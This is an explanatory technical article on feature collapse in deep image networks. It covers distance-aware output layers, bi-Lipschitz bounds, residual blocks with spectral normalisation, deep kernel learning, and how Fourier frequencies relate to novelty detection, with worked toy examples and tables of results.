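# Feature collapse in deep networks: which image frequencies survive, and whether they are enough to notice novelty

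## What feature collapse is and how an image is split into frequencies

Feature collapse is a failure in which a neural network gives clearly different inputs nearly the same internal representation. It matters most for novelty detection, which means flagging inputs unlike anything in the network's training data. For example, an astronomer who sorts galaxies automatically wants the software to pass strange objects to a person instead of confidently assigning them a known type. A detector that uses the network's internal representation can't detect differences that the representation has lost. One influential account holds that image networks lose differences in fine detail but keep differences in coarse structure. Testing this account requires a precise definition of collapse and a way to separate fine detail from coarse structure.

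### Features, distances and confidence

An image classifier turns a long list of pixel values into a label in two stages. The feature extractor, which contains most of the network's layers, computes a list of numbers called features. The output layer then computes the label from the features alone. If f is the feature extractor and x and y are two images, the feature distance between them is ‖f(x) − f(y)‖, the straight-line distance between their lists of features.

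The usual output layer, called softmax, divides the feature space into one region per class and grows more confident away from the borders, whether or not any training data lie there. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) show this in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* with a toy dataset of two interleaved crescents, where a softmax network is certain everywhere except along the border. The confidence of a distance-aware output layer instead falls as features move away from those of the training data. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) prove in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that some such dependence on distance is necessary for the best worst-case performance on unfamiliar inputs.

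A simple distance-aware layer comes from van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, the paper that gave feature collapse its name. Each class c has a centroid e_c, a running average of the features of its training examples. Leaving out a learned weight matrix and a scaling factor, the confidence that x belongs to class c is

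$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert f(x)-e_c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where σ sets how quickly confidence fades. At the centroid the confidence is 1, and far from every centroid it is close to 0 for all classes, which marks the input as novel.

Suppose an input consists of two numbers, (x₁, x₂). Training examples of class A scatter around (1, 0) and those of class B around (−1, 0), and x₂ rarely leaves the range from −1 to 1. Let σ = 1. If the feature extractor leaves both numbers unchanged, a typical member of class A such as (1.2, 0.3) lies at a squared distance of 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 from its centroid and gets a confidence of exp(−0.065), or about 0.94. The novel input (1, 4) lies at a squared distance of 16 from the same centroid and gets exp(−8), or about 0.0003, so the layer separates it from the training data as intended.

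If the extractor outputs only x₁, the centroid of class A becomes the single number 1, and so does the novel input (1, 4). Its distance to the centroid is therefore zero and its confidence is exactly 1, higher than the 0.98 that the genuine member (1.2, 0.3) receives. The output layer measures distance correctly, but the extractor has already discarded the difference of 4. Liu and colleagues observed the same failure in a real network on the crescents, where a distance-aware last layer on degenerate features stayed confident far from the data.

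### Why training permits collapse

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the training labels. In the example above, the label depends only on the sign of x₁. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020) analyse a problem of this kind, in which x₁ and x₂ are both drawn at random from a standard bell curve and the label has a small chance of being flipped. The best possible decision rule is sign(x₁), so an extractor can discard x₂ without making any more mistakes on the training data.

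With some output layers, discarding information even lowers the loss. In the exponential layer, the loss term for an example's own class is −log K, which equals half the squared distance to the centroid when σ = 1. The example (1.2, 0.3) contributes 0.065 if the extractor keeps both numbers, and 0.045 of that comes from x₂. Dropping x₂ leaves 0.02. The term that pushes the example away from the other class rises by about 0.004, so the total still falls. More generally, Smith (2022) explains in *Structure and Uncertainty in Deep Learning* that centroid methods reach their lowest loss when every member of a class lands on one point, and that methods with a straight decision border benefit from pushing examples as far from the border as possible. Neither objective has a term for inputs that are absent from the training set.

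Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) turned this reasoning into a theorem in *Domain Feature Collapse*. They split an input into class features, which predict the label, and domain features, which all the training images share (such as being X-rays). If the two parts are statistically independent, and if training finds the most compressed representation that still predicts the label, then the representation contains no information about the domain. They use this to explain why models trained on medical images do badly at flagging handwritten digits, which no person would confuse with a scan. The false-positive rate was 53% at a threshold set for 95% true positives, compared with 0% for a perfect detector and 95% for guessing.

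That figure is poor for a detector but still much better than guessing, so some domain information must have survived. Yang and colleagues accept that ordinary training does not compress to the theoretical limit, and they extend the argument to partial compression. In another of their comparisons, features from a network pretrained on varied images, with no further training on the narrow dataset, lowered the false-positive rate to 0.9% on images from outside the domain, but the rate was 79.7% on new classes from inside it. Features can capture one kind of difference well and another poorly, so it makes sense to ask exactly what a given extractor loses.

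### Collapse, invariance and two neighbouring terms

A good classifier also works mostly by discarding differences. van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020) consider the input (1, 1000) in the sign(x₁) problem. If x₂ is a medical measurement, a value of 1000 is alarming and a detector should flag it, but if x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet, the model is right to ignore it. The training data are identical in both cases, so deciding between them requires knowing what x₂ means. Engineers build in some insensitivities on purpose. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position of an image because an object that moves sideways usually keeps its label. Collapse is harmful when it erases a difference that would have revealed a novel input, but the same merging of features can be a useful invariance in another application.

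Some authors use "feature collapse" for a useful kind of merging. In *Feature Collapse* (Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson, 2023), it means that parts of an input which play the same role in a task receive the same representation. Two patches of grass differ pixel by pixel, but a network that represents both identically has in a sense acquired the concept of grass. The paper's experiments use a vocabulary of 1,200 words divided into three concepts, and the network must sort sentences into 1,000 classes after seeing five examples of each. When some words were much rarer than others, a plain network failed to collapse its weights by concept and classified 45% of test sentences correctly. Rescaling every word's representation to a common mean and spread restored the collapse and raised accuracy to 100%. In this setting, merging makes generalisation possible, and no novel input is involved.

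Neural collapse is different from feature collapse. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three families of image networks on seven datasets and continued long after the networks classified nearly all training images correctly. In this late phase, the last-layer features of all training images in a class converged to one point, the class mean, and the class means spread out with equal lengths and equal angles between them. Neural collapse describes the last-layer features of training images of the same class and does not determine where the features of a novel image fall.

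The toy example shows that neural collapse and feature collapse can occur separately. An extractor could send every training example of class A to exactly (1, 0) and still send the novel input (1, 4) to (1, 4), which would be complete neural collapse without feature collapse. The extractor that outputs x₁ leaves the training examples spread out but maps the novel input into the middle of them, so it has feature collapse without neural collapse. Studies disagree on whether tight class clusters help detect novel inputs. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that CenterLoss, a training term that pulls features toward their class centre, makes detection worse, whereas other work cited by Yang and colleagues uses the geometry of neural collapse to detect novel inputs. From here on, "feature collapse" means that distinct inputs have nearly identical features, and the cases of interest are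 those where one of the inputs is novel.

### Bounds on stretching and shrinking

Mathematicians describe how far a function distorts distances by its Lipschitz constant, the smallest L for which

$$\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert \le L\,\lVert x-y\rVert \quad \text{for all } x, y.$$

A small L makes the features smooth: a slight change in the image cannot cause a large jump. It does nothing against collapse. A function that outputs the same constant for every input satisfies the inequality for any L and merges everything. Protection needs a bound from below as well. A function is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive numbers L₁ and L₂ such that

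$$L_1\lVert x-y\rVert \le \lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert \le L_2\lVert x-y\rVert \quad \text{for all } x, y.$$

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) call the lower bound sensitivity and the upper bound smoothness in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. Designers commonly try to achieve both by combining residual blocks, which add a learned change to their input, with spectral normalisation, which rescales a layer's weights to keep its Lipschitz constant below a chosen coefficient.

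A positive L₁ rules out exact merging, but it does not guarantee that a detector succeeds, because L₁ may be small. The standard measure of a detector's success is the AUROC. It is the share of all pairs of one novel and one familiar input in which the detector scores the novel input as more novel, with ties counting half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

The table applies this to four inputs, using distance from the class A centroid as the novelty score. One familiar input, (2.2, 0), is an unusual member of class A.

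| Feature extractor | Familiar (1.2, 0.3) | Familiar (2.2, 0) | Novel (1, 4) | Novel (1.5, −6) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps x₁ and x₂ | 0.36 | 1.20 | 4.00 | 6.02 | 1.00 |
| Keeps x₁, shrinks x₂ to a quarter | 0.21 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 0.75 |
| Keeps x₁ only | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The extractor in the middle row is bi-Lipschitz, with L₁ = 1/4 and L₂ = 1, so it keeps distinct inputs distinct. But the novel input (1, 4) is now closer to the centroid than the unusual familiar input, so the detector ranks that pair wrongly. The score of 0.25 in the bottom row is partly due to the tiny sample. Over many inputs, with x₁ distributed the same way in both groups, it would approach 0.5.

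All these definitions also depend on the choice of distance between inputs. Liu and colleagues ask for a distance that reflects meaningful differences. The distance between two sentences, for example, should depend on their meaning and not on how many words differ. For images, the easy choice is pixel distance, which combines changes in lighting, shifted edges and grainy texture into a single number. Fourier analysis separates these differences by frequency.

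### Images as sums of waves

Any digital image is a sum of waves, patterns of light and dark stripes that repeat at regular intervals. Each wave has a direction and a spatial frequency, the number of cycles that fit across the image. A slow gradient from a bright sky to dark ground needs mostly low frequencies. Fur, print and sharp edges need high ones. For a greyscale image z with M × N pixels, the two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform finds how much of each wave the image contains:

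$$Z_{uv}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{MN}}\sum_{x}\sum_{y} z_{xy}\,e^{-2\pi i\left(ux/M+vy/N\right)}.$$

Here x and y are pixel coordinates, and u and v count the cycles along each axis. The coefficient Z_uv is a complex number. Its size gives the wave's strength, and its angle gives the wave's phase, which determines where the bright stripes fall. A nearly identical inverse formula adds the waves together to recover the original image exactly. When direction does not matter, we can group waves by radial frequency, √(u² + v²).

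A low-pass filter sets all coefficients above a cutoff frequency to zero and converts the rest back into an image, which looks like a blurred copy of the original. A high-pass filter keeps only the coefficients above the cutoff, which produces outlines and texture on a flat grey background. The two filtered images add up to the original. The transform with this scaling amounts to a rotation of the coordinate axes, which leaves lengths unchanged. The squared pixel distance between two images therefore equals the squared distance between their low-pass versions plus the squared distance between their high-pass versions, so we can measure how much of the difference is coarse and how much is fine.

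A four-pixel image can be split into frequencies by hand. Image P has the pixels 8 and 6 in its top row and 4 and 0 in its bottom row. A two-by-two image has only four waves, each a pattern of plus and minus signs. To get a wave's coefficient, we apply its signs to the pixels, add them up, and divide by √4 = 2. The uniform wave has only plus signs, so its coefficient is (8 + 6 + 4 + 0)/2 = 9. The top-against-bottom wave gives (8 + 6 − 4 − 0)/2 = 5, the left-against-right wave gives (8 + 4 − 6 − 0)/2 = 3, and the checkerboard gives (8 − 6 − 4 + 0)/2 = −1. A second image, Q, has 11 and 3 in its top row and 1 and 3 in its bottom row.

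| Wave | Radial frequency | Coefficient in P | Coefficient in Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform grey | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Top against bottom | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Left against right | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Checkerboard | 1.41 | −1 | 5 |

The squares of P's pixels sum to 64 + 36 + 16 + 0 = 116, and so do the squares of its coefficients, 81 + 25 + 9 + 1. Removing the checkerboard, the finest wave, changes P's top row to 8.5 and 5.5 and its bottom row to 3.5 and 0.5. Q becomes the same image, because the two differed only in the checkerboard, by 6 units of pixel distance. A copy of P with every pixel brighter by 1 is only 2 units from P, but that difference is entirely in the uniform wave, so the filter preserves it. A feature extractor that kept only low frequencies would therefore merge P and Q but still separate P from its brighter copy, even though P and Q are further apart.

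### Where the power lies, and why that is not the information

The power of a wave in an image is the square of its coefficient's size (some papers use the size without squaring). Leaving out uniform brightness, the two coarser patterns in P hold 34 of 35 units of power. Photographs of the natural world also have most of their power in coarse patterns. *Spectrally-Guided Diffusion Noise Schedules* (2026) describes this with the usual power law, in which average power at radial frequency k is roughly βk^α, where β is the overall contrast and α is negative. *Multiscale relevance of natural images* reports an exponent of −2.0 ± 0.1 at low frequencies for a savanna photograph cut into fifteen patches. With that exponent, doubling the frequency divides the power of a typical wave by four.

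High frequencies partly make up for this because a ring of larger radius contains more waves. With an exponent of −2, each doubling of frequency (1 to 2 cycles, 2 to 4, 4 to 8) holds about the same total power. In an image 32 pixels wide, like those of the standard test set CIFAR-10, frequencies run up to 16 cycles along each axis. By this rule, the waves between 1 and 4 cycles make up about 6% of all waves between 1 and 16 but hold half of their power. The choice of bands therefore affects what one measures. *Beyond Compression* (2026), a study of image representations, uses twelve bands that widen with frequency so that the upper ones contain enough signal to analyze.

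*Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021) plots the spectra of a random sample of CIFAR-10 images and finds that most have their power concentrated at low frequencies. The JPEG format has long relied on this imbalance by storing high-frequency coefficients coarsely. Smith notes that viewers perceive little difference.

High frequencies can hold important information despite their low power, because power measures contrast and a faint pattern can decide what an image shows. A hairline fracture, for example, adds almost no power to an X-ray image. A power spectrum also doesn't identify an image's content, because it omits phase. Swapping the left and right columns of P changes the coefficients to 9, 5, −3 and 1. Every wave keeps the same power, but the new picture lies √40, about 6.3 units, from the original. Photographs can also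 differ in content and have similar spectra. The fifteen savanna patches range from plain sky to tangled branches, yet their spectra nearly coincide. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) recounts a harsher test, in which the physicist Daniel Ruderman reduced greyscale nature photographs to pure black and white. The correction term in the exponent of the power law moved only from 0.19 to 0.20.

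Feature collapse depends on the difference between two images, which can lie mostly at high frequencies even when each image has most of its power at low frequencies. Excluding uniform brightness, P and Q each have most of their power at low frequencies, but their difference is a pure checkerboard.

Image networks shrink their feature maps by decimation (keeping only every n-th sample), which cannot preserve frequencies above a certain limit. Smith and colleagues connect this loss to feature collapse, and argue that suitably constrained networks approximately preserve distances between the low-pass versions of images. If they are right, an extractor would treat pairs like P and Q very differently from pairs that differ in brightness or overall shape. This has to be checked against actual networks. Even if it is confirmed, a detector could still miss novel images, since they may differ from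 familiar ones mainly in the frequencies that disappear, or their coarse differences may be too small to stand out from the ordinary variety of familiar images. The two questions are therefore which differences between images survive in the features, and whether those differences are enough to detect novelty.

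## Two Gaussian blobs and a deep kernel: collapse made visible

Collapse becomes visible with two-dimensional inputs because a plot can show every input next to its features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) used two Gaussian blobs, which are round clouds of points, as two classes. They trained networks to tell the clouds apart, then fed in a regular grid of points that belong to neither class. They marked one grid point, far from both clouds, with a star so that readers can follow it.

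An unconstrained extractor flattened the whole plane onto a line. This is enough for the task, because a point's position on the line identifies which cloud it belongs to. But the star, which started in an empty region, landed on top of class data, where a distance-aware output layer would classify it confidently. A second extractor, built from residual blocks with spectral normalisation, distorted the grid only moderately and kept the star away from the classes. The experiment is an illustration, with one plot per network and no measure of how much distance each one lost. Why training flattened the plane and what the constraint guarantees can both be answered more precisely.

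### Why a deep kernel rewards merging

The experiment comes from a study of deep kernel learning, which places a Gaussian process on top of a feature extractor. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that treats the unknown function as random. Its kernel sets the correlation r between the function's values at two inputs. A common choice is r = exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the inputs, so close points have a correlation near 1 and distant points near 0. If the function's variance is 1 at every point, the remaining variance at another point after one noise-free observation is 1 − r², which is 0 at a distance of 0 and 0.98 at a distance of 2.

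Deep kernel learning measures d between features instead of raw inputs. If the extractor puts a novel input on top of a training point, r is 1 and the model has no uncertainty left about it. Training adjusts the extractor and the kernel together to maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training targets under the model. For N training inputs with targets **t**, its logarithm is

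$$\log p(\mathbf t) = -\tfrac12\log\left|K+\sigma_n^2 I\right| \;-\; \tfrac12\,\mathbf t^\top\left(K+\sigma_n^2 I\right)^{-1}\mathbf t \;+\; \text{constant}.$$

K is the matrix of kernel values for all pairs of training points, and σ_n² is the noise variance. The first term is the complexity penalty and the second is the data fit. For two points without noise, the determinant |K| is 1 − r², which is the variance that remains at one point once the value at the other is known. For more points, it is a product of such remaining variances. A small determinant means that the values at the training points can largely be predicted from one another, and a flexible extractor can achieve this by moving the points' features together. Flattening the features from a plane onto a line brings them closer because it removes one coordinate's contribution to every distance.

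*The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) explains how the penalty can come to dominate. Most kernels have an adjustable overall variance s. If we factor s out of both the kernel and the noise, the data fit becomes −q/(2s), where q depends on the targets and the features, and the penalty contributes −(N/2) log s. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s = q/N, so the data fit equals −N/2 whatever the extractor does. In their toy problem with 200 data points, the data-fit curves did settle near −100. The correlation between almost any two inputs approached 1, and runs with weaker correlation ended with a worse marginal likelihood. The fitted curve was jagged, and an ordinary network trained on squared error overfitted less. Van Amersfoort and colleagues conclude that the shrinking determinant causes feature collapse, and that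 if the noise can also go to zero, merging training points can raise the objective without limit.

In *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025) object that s is not fixed, because its best value, q/N, changes with the features. The complexity penalty therefore still contains a data-fit term. They add that the original argument would also apply to an ordinary Gaussian process with an adjustable length scale. If it were correct, training would always stretch the length scale until the fit was almost a straight line, which does not happen in practice.

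Two training points are enough to show how much of the collapse argument holds. With no noise and the best value of s, the objective (leaving out constants) is ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r)) if both targets are 1, and the negative of that if the targets are 1 and −1.

| Feature distance | Correlation r | Log determinant | Objective, equal targets | Objective, opposite targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.135 | −0.02 | 0.14 | −0.14 |
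| 0.5 | 0.882 | −1.51 | 1.39 | −1.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | −4.61 | 3.00 | −3.00 |

The objection is correct for points with opposite targets. The determinant still falls as they approach each other, but the remaining data-fit term more than cancels the gain. Merging points with equal targets, however, improves the objective without limit. The objective therefore favours an extractor that discards every difference irrelevant to the targets, as in the sign(x₁) problem, and this extractor discards those differences in novel inputs too.

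Classification requires an approximation because class labels do not follow a bell curve, but the incentive is similar. The approximate objective penalises the Gaussian process for moving away from its prior, the distribution it has before it is fitted to data. Smith explains that mapping each class to a single point keeps this penalty low, because the process then needs to move away from the prior at only one point per class.

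### The first remedy: a penalty on the gradient

The 2020 paper that introduced the centroid model tried to prevent collapse by adding a term to the loss. The gradient of the summed class confidences K_c(x) lists how fast their total changes as each input number changes. van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020) penalise any departure of the gradient's length from 1:

$$\lambda\left(\Big\lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c(x)\Big\rVert^2-1\right)^2.$$

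The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. This version is two-sided, meaning that it discourages gradients that are too short as well as too long. A one-sided version penalizes only gradients longer than 1, so it enforces only smoothness. On the two crescents, the models with no penalty and with the one-sided penalty both had patches of high confidence outside the training data. With the two-sided penalty, confidence faded in every direction away from the crescents.

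The authors call their explanation speculative. The penalty requires the output to respond to some change in the input, but the gradient is a single direction, and the penalty has no effect on directions at right angles to it. An extractor that outputs only x₁ can therefore meet the target at a training point while ignoring x₂. A colour image from CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers rather than two, and the model has ten class confidences. By the dimension count in Smith, at least 3,062 independent directions of small change leave all ten confidences unaffected at any given image.

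The penalty nevertheless helped when the architecture was held fixed. A ResNet-18, a standard residual network, had to separate CIFAR-10, small photographs of animals and vehicles, from SVHN, photographs of house numbers. Its AUROC was 0.861 without the penalty and 0.927 with it, while its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.2% to 93.2%. The same network with an ordinary softmax output reached 0.906, so the distance-aware layer outperformed softmax only with the penalty. A small network trained on clothing images and tested on handwritten digits gained much less. Its AUROC rose from 0.948 to 0.955 at the best penalty weight and fell to 0.934 at the heaviest, which suggests that the benefit depends on the data and on careful tuning.

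The other drawback is slower training. An epoch, one pass through the training data, took 103 seconds with the penalty and 27 without. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that the method failed to produce a reasonable model with a larger network on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It attributes this to the penalty and uses spectral normalisation instead. The penalty is still in use. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, implements it with a weight of 0.5. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to such methods, presents it as the protection against collapse, but explains only that it holds the Lipschitz constant at 1, leaving out the lower side of the penalty, which discourages merging.

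### How a residual block limits shrinking

The constrained extractor in the two-blob experiment relies on its architecture. A residual block computes f(x) = x + g(x), where g is the learned correction. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of g. For any two inputs x and y,

$$\begin{aligned}
\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert &= \lVert (x-y)+(g(x)-g(y))\rVert\\
&\ge \lVert x-y\rVert-\lVert g(x)-g(y)\rVert\\
&\ge (1-L)\,\lVert x-y\rVert .
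\end{aligned}$$

The second line is the reverse triangle inequality: a vector shortens by at most the length of the vector added to it. The third line holds because g can move the two inputs relative to each other by at most L‖x − y‖. If L is below 1, the lower bound is positive and distinct inputs stay distinct. The ordinary triangle inequality gives the upper bound, (1 + L)‖x − y‖. *Invertible Residual Networks* (Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues, 2018) states the same lower bound in another form: the inverse of the block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(1 − L).

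No better general bound exists, because if g(x) = −Lx, then f(x) = (1 − L)x, and every distance is multiplied by exactly 1 − L. The appendix of the frequency paper by Smith and colleagues incorrectly prints the lower bound as 1/(1 + L). For L = 0.5, that bound would mean f keeps at least 0.67 of the original distance, but in this example it keeps only 0.5.

In the sign(x₁) problem, a block that deletes x₂ needs the correction g(x) = (0, −x₂), whose Lipschitz constant is 1. If that constant is limited to 0.5, the block can remove at most half of x₂. The novel input (1, 4) then moves to (1, 2) at worst. If the centroid of class A stays at (1, 0), the confidence with σ = 1 is exp(−2), or about 0.14, whereas complete deletion would give 1.

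Spectral normalisation imposes the limit on g. The learned part usually alternates linear layers, such as convolutions, with a simple function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is its largest stretching factor, called the spectral norm of its weight matrix W. Given an estimate σ̃ of that norm and a chosen coefficient c, the method replaces W with

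$$\tilde W=\begin{cases} cW/\tilde\sigma & \text{if } \tilde\sigma>c,\\ W & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A layer that multiplies x₁ by 3 and x₂ by 1 has a spectral norm of 3. Normalising it to c = 0.9 changes the factors to 0.9 and 0.3. Both directions shrink by the same ratio, so spectral normalisation does not prevent collapse in a network without the residual connection. The connection adds the input back to the output of g, and normalisation keeps g too weak to cancel that input, which gives the lower bound on distances.

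The usual way to estimate the norm is power iteration, which multiplies a random vector alternately by W and its transpose. The vector turns toward the direction that W stretches most. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so a layer's norm can slightly exceed its coefficient. Behrmann and colleagues therefore calculated the norms exactly after training to confirm that their networks met the condition.

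### How loose the guarantee becomes

A deep network applies many blocks in sequence, and their bounds multiply. If n blocks all have the same L, the final feature distance lies between (1 − L)ⁿ and (1 + L)ⁿ times the input distance. For ten blocks at L = 0.5, the factors are about 0.00098 and 57.7. Two pairs of inputs with the same input distance can therefore have feature distances that differ by a factor of up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

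We can construct such a network by using g(x) = (0.5x₁, −0.5x₂) in each of the ten blocks. Together, the blocks stretch a one-unit difference in x₁ to 57.7 units and shrink a one-unit difference in x₂ to 0.00098. If they instead leave x₁ unchanged and still shrink x₂, the novel input (1, 4) ends at (1, 0.004), and the model's confidence in class A rounds to 1.00. The network is bi-Lipschitz, but the detector fails almost as badly as if x₂ had disappeared.

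Real networks may stay well inside these limits. The two-dimensional experiments of van Amersfoort and colleagues used four residual layers with a coefficient of 0.95, which guarantees only 0.000006 of the original distance, yet the plotted grid kept its shape far better than that. *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Lojasiewicz Networks* (2024) compares coefficients more directly, using a three-block network on the crescents. Raising the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the permitted ratio between the largest and smallest stretch from 1.8 to 6,859, but the map of uncertainty hardly changed. The proof can't explain this stability at the higher coefficient, so the explanation must lie in what training does within those limits, at least on this simple dataset.

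The guarantee is even weaker for image networks, because most of them contain batch normalisation. For each channel (one of the parallel maps of numbers that make up the features), this layer subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and multiplies by a learned scale γ. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of |γ| to the standard deviation in any channel, so a single channel with little variation can make it large. In 15 trained Wide ResNets (residual networks with many channels per layer), van Amersfoort and colleagues found ratios of up to about 12, and 95% of the channels had a ratio above 1. If g has two convolutions with Lipschitz constants limited to 0.9, and a batch normalisation with a constant of 12 between them, its own constant can be up to 9.7.

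*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) combined spectral normalisation with a Gaussian process output but normalised only the convolutions. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also limited batch normalisation by scaling down γ. Smith points out that, as a side effect, the layer can no longer amplify weak signals to a standard size.

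Even with this correction, the lower bound does not cover the networks that van Amersfoort and colleagues trained on photographs. They set the coefficient L to 3, the lowest value that did not significantly reduce accuracy. The factor 1 − L is then −2, and the bound is trivial because distances are never negative. For example, g(x) = −x has a Lipschitz constant of 1, well within the limit, yet x + g(x) maps every input to zero. The derivation also assumes that x and g(x) have the same size, whereas these networks shrink their feature maps, and a network whose output has fewer dimensions than its input cannot be bi-Lipschitz. The residual bound motivates the design of these image models, but evidence that they work has to come from experiments.

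### The photograph test changes two things at once

The main experiment on photographs again used CIFAR-10 for training and SVHN as the novel data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two existing deep kernel methods, SV-DKL and GPDNN, each with two feature extractors. Both methods replace the full training set with a small number of learned reference points, which makes the Gaussian process practical to compute. The group's own method, DUE, is GPDNN with the constrained extractor.

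| Method | VGG-19, no constraint: AUROC | VGG-19, no constraint: accuracy | Wide ResNet, constrained: AUROC | Wide ResNet, constrained: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 0.498 | 93.6% | 0.959 | 95.7% |
| GPDNN | 0.876 | 93.7% | 0.958 | 95.6% |

Without the constraint, SV-DKL classified 93.6% of familiar images correctly but detected house numbers no better than chance. Accuracy alone does not reveal this failure. Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022) make the same point in *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty* with two small networks trained on the crescents. Both reached about 99% accuracy, but in a two-dimensional projection of their features, the two classes overlapped strongly in one network and were separated in the other.

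The paper that reports the photograph test concludes that constraints on the extractor are crucial for good uncertainty in deep kernel learning. The table can't establish this, because its columns differ in architecture as well as in the constraint, and it has no unconstrained Wide ResNet. VGG-19 is a plain stack of layers, while the Wide ResNet has 28 layers, residual connections and higher accuracy. Any of these differences could improve detection even without spectral normalisation.

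The nearest substitute in the same paper is a Wide ResNet with a softmax output and no spectral normalisation, which scored 0.932. That is 0.056 above the unconstrained GPDNN, about two thirds of the gap between GPDNN's two scores. The comparison is imperfect because the output layer also changes, but it suggests that much of the improvement may come from the architecture. The Wide ResNet version of the method by Liu, Lin and colleagues reached 0.940, which is 0.008 above the softmax network and within the reported uncertainty of the two averages. DUE's advantage of 0.026 over softmax is larger, but it combines the effects of the constraint and the Gaussian process.

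The 0.498 is also hard to interpret as a measure of feature collapse. GPDNN reached 0.876 with the same VGG-19 architecture, so the architecture alone does not force detection down to chance. The two methods train their extractors through different output layers, and SV-DKL places its reference points on a fixed grid. The low score could come from merged features, from an output layer that fails to use the remaining differences, or from both. The AUROC reflects only the final uncertainty, so distinguishing these explanations would require measuring feature distances directly. Isolating the effect of spectral normalisation would require training the same Wide ResNet and Gaussian process with and without it. Later work on novelty detectors includes cleaner ablations that are closer to this comparison.

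## Strided convolution: why shrinking a feature map merges images

Image networks apply residual blocks and also shrink their feature maps. If the features contain fewer numbers than the image, some images must merge, whatever the weights are. Which images merge depends on how the network shrinks the maps, and the explanation in terms of image frequencies starts from this step.

### No map to fewer dimensions is bi-Lipschitz

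In the simplest case, a continuous extractor f turns a point in the plane into a single number. For each point p on any given circle, let h(p) be f(p) minus the value of f at the opposite point. Moving p halfway round the circle swaps it with its opposite, which reverses the sign of h. Because h is continuous, it must be zero somewhere along the way, so f gives two opposite points the same output. The circle can have any size, so the merged points can be any distance apart.

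For more dimensions, suppose that f turns n numbers into m, with m smaller than n, and that f is bi-Lipschitz. Smith and colleagues derive a contradiction:

1. The lower bound, with its positive factor L₁, rules out exact merging, so f is one-to-one.
2. By the upper bound, f is continuous. The lower bound also makes the inverse continuous, since ‖x − y‖ is at most ‖f(x) − f(y)‖/L₁. Mathematicians call such a map a homeomorphism between its inputs and its outputs.
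3. Append n − m zeros to every output. The result is a continuous one-to-one map from n dimensions to n dimensions.
4. Brouwer's theorem on the invariance of domain implies that the outputs of such a map form an open set, which contains a small n-dimensional ball around each of its points. But every padded output ends in 0, and the slightest change to that 0 leaves the set. So f cannot exist.

The last two steps assume only that the map is continuous and one-to-one, so any continuous extractor with fewer outputs than inputs gives some pairs of different images identical outputs. The circle argument also extends to higher dimensions. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous map from a sphere in m + 1 dimensions to m numbers gives some pair of opposite points the same output. Such a sphere can be centred on any image, with any radius, if we ignore the limits on pixel values.

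The proof follows from textbook topology, but Smith and colleagues point out that earlier work on distance-aware networks had overlooked it. The theorem does not show that photographs merge. If x₂ is 0 for every input that occurs, an extractor that outputs only x₁ preserves all the distances between those inputs. Photographs fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so an extractor could in principle merge only patterns of static. Determining what a real network merges requires examining its layers.

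### Decimation and aliasing

A convolution computes a weighted sum of neighbouring samples at every position, and a strided convolution with stride 2 computes it only at every second position. For the samples 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 and a filter that adds each sample to its right neighbour, wrapping round at the end, the ordinary convolution gives 4, 5, 5, 6, 14, 11, 8, 9. Stride 2 gives 4, 5, 14, 8, which is every second entry of that list. Keeping only every second entry is called decimation. In an image, stride 2 in both directions keeps one position in four.

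Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, splits max-pooling in the same way, into a step that takes the largest value in a small window at every position and a step that decimates the result. Smith extends this split to a whole residual block. ReLU and batch normalisation treat each position separately, so they give the same result before or after decimation. A convolution that follows a decimation can move ahead of it if we spread its filter weights apart by the same factor. Any shrinking block of this type is therefore equivalent to a block that keeps every position, followed by one decimation, which training cannot change because it has no weights.

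Decimation merges waves of different frequencies. The table shows two waves over eight samples.

| Wave | All eight samples | Every second sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cycle | 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71 | 1, 0, −1, 0 |
| 3 cycles | 1, −0.71, 0, 0.71, −1, 0.71, 0, −0.71 | 1, 0, −1, 0 |

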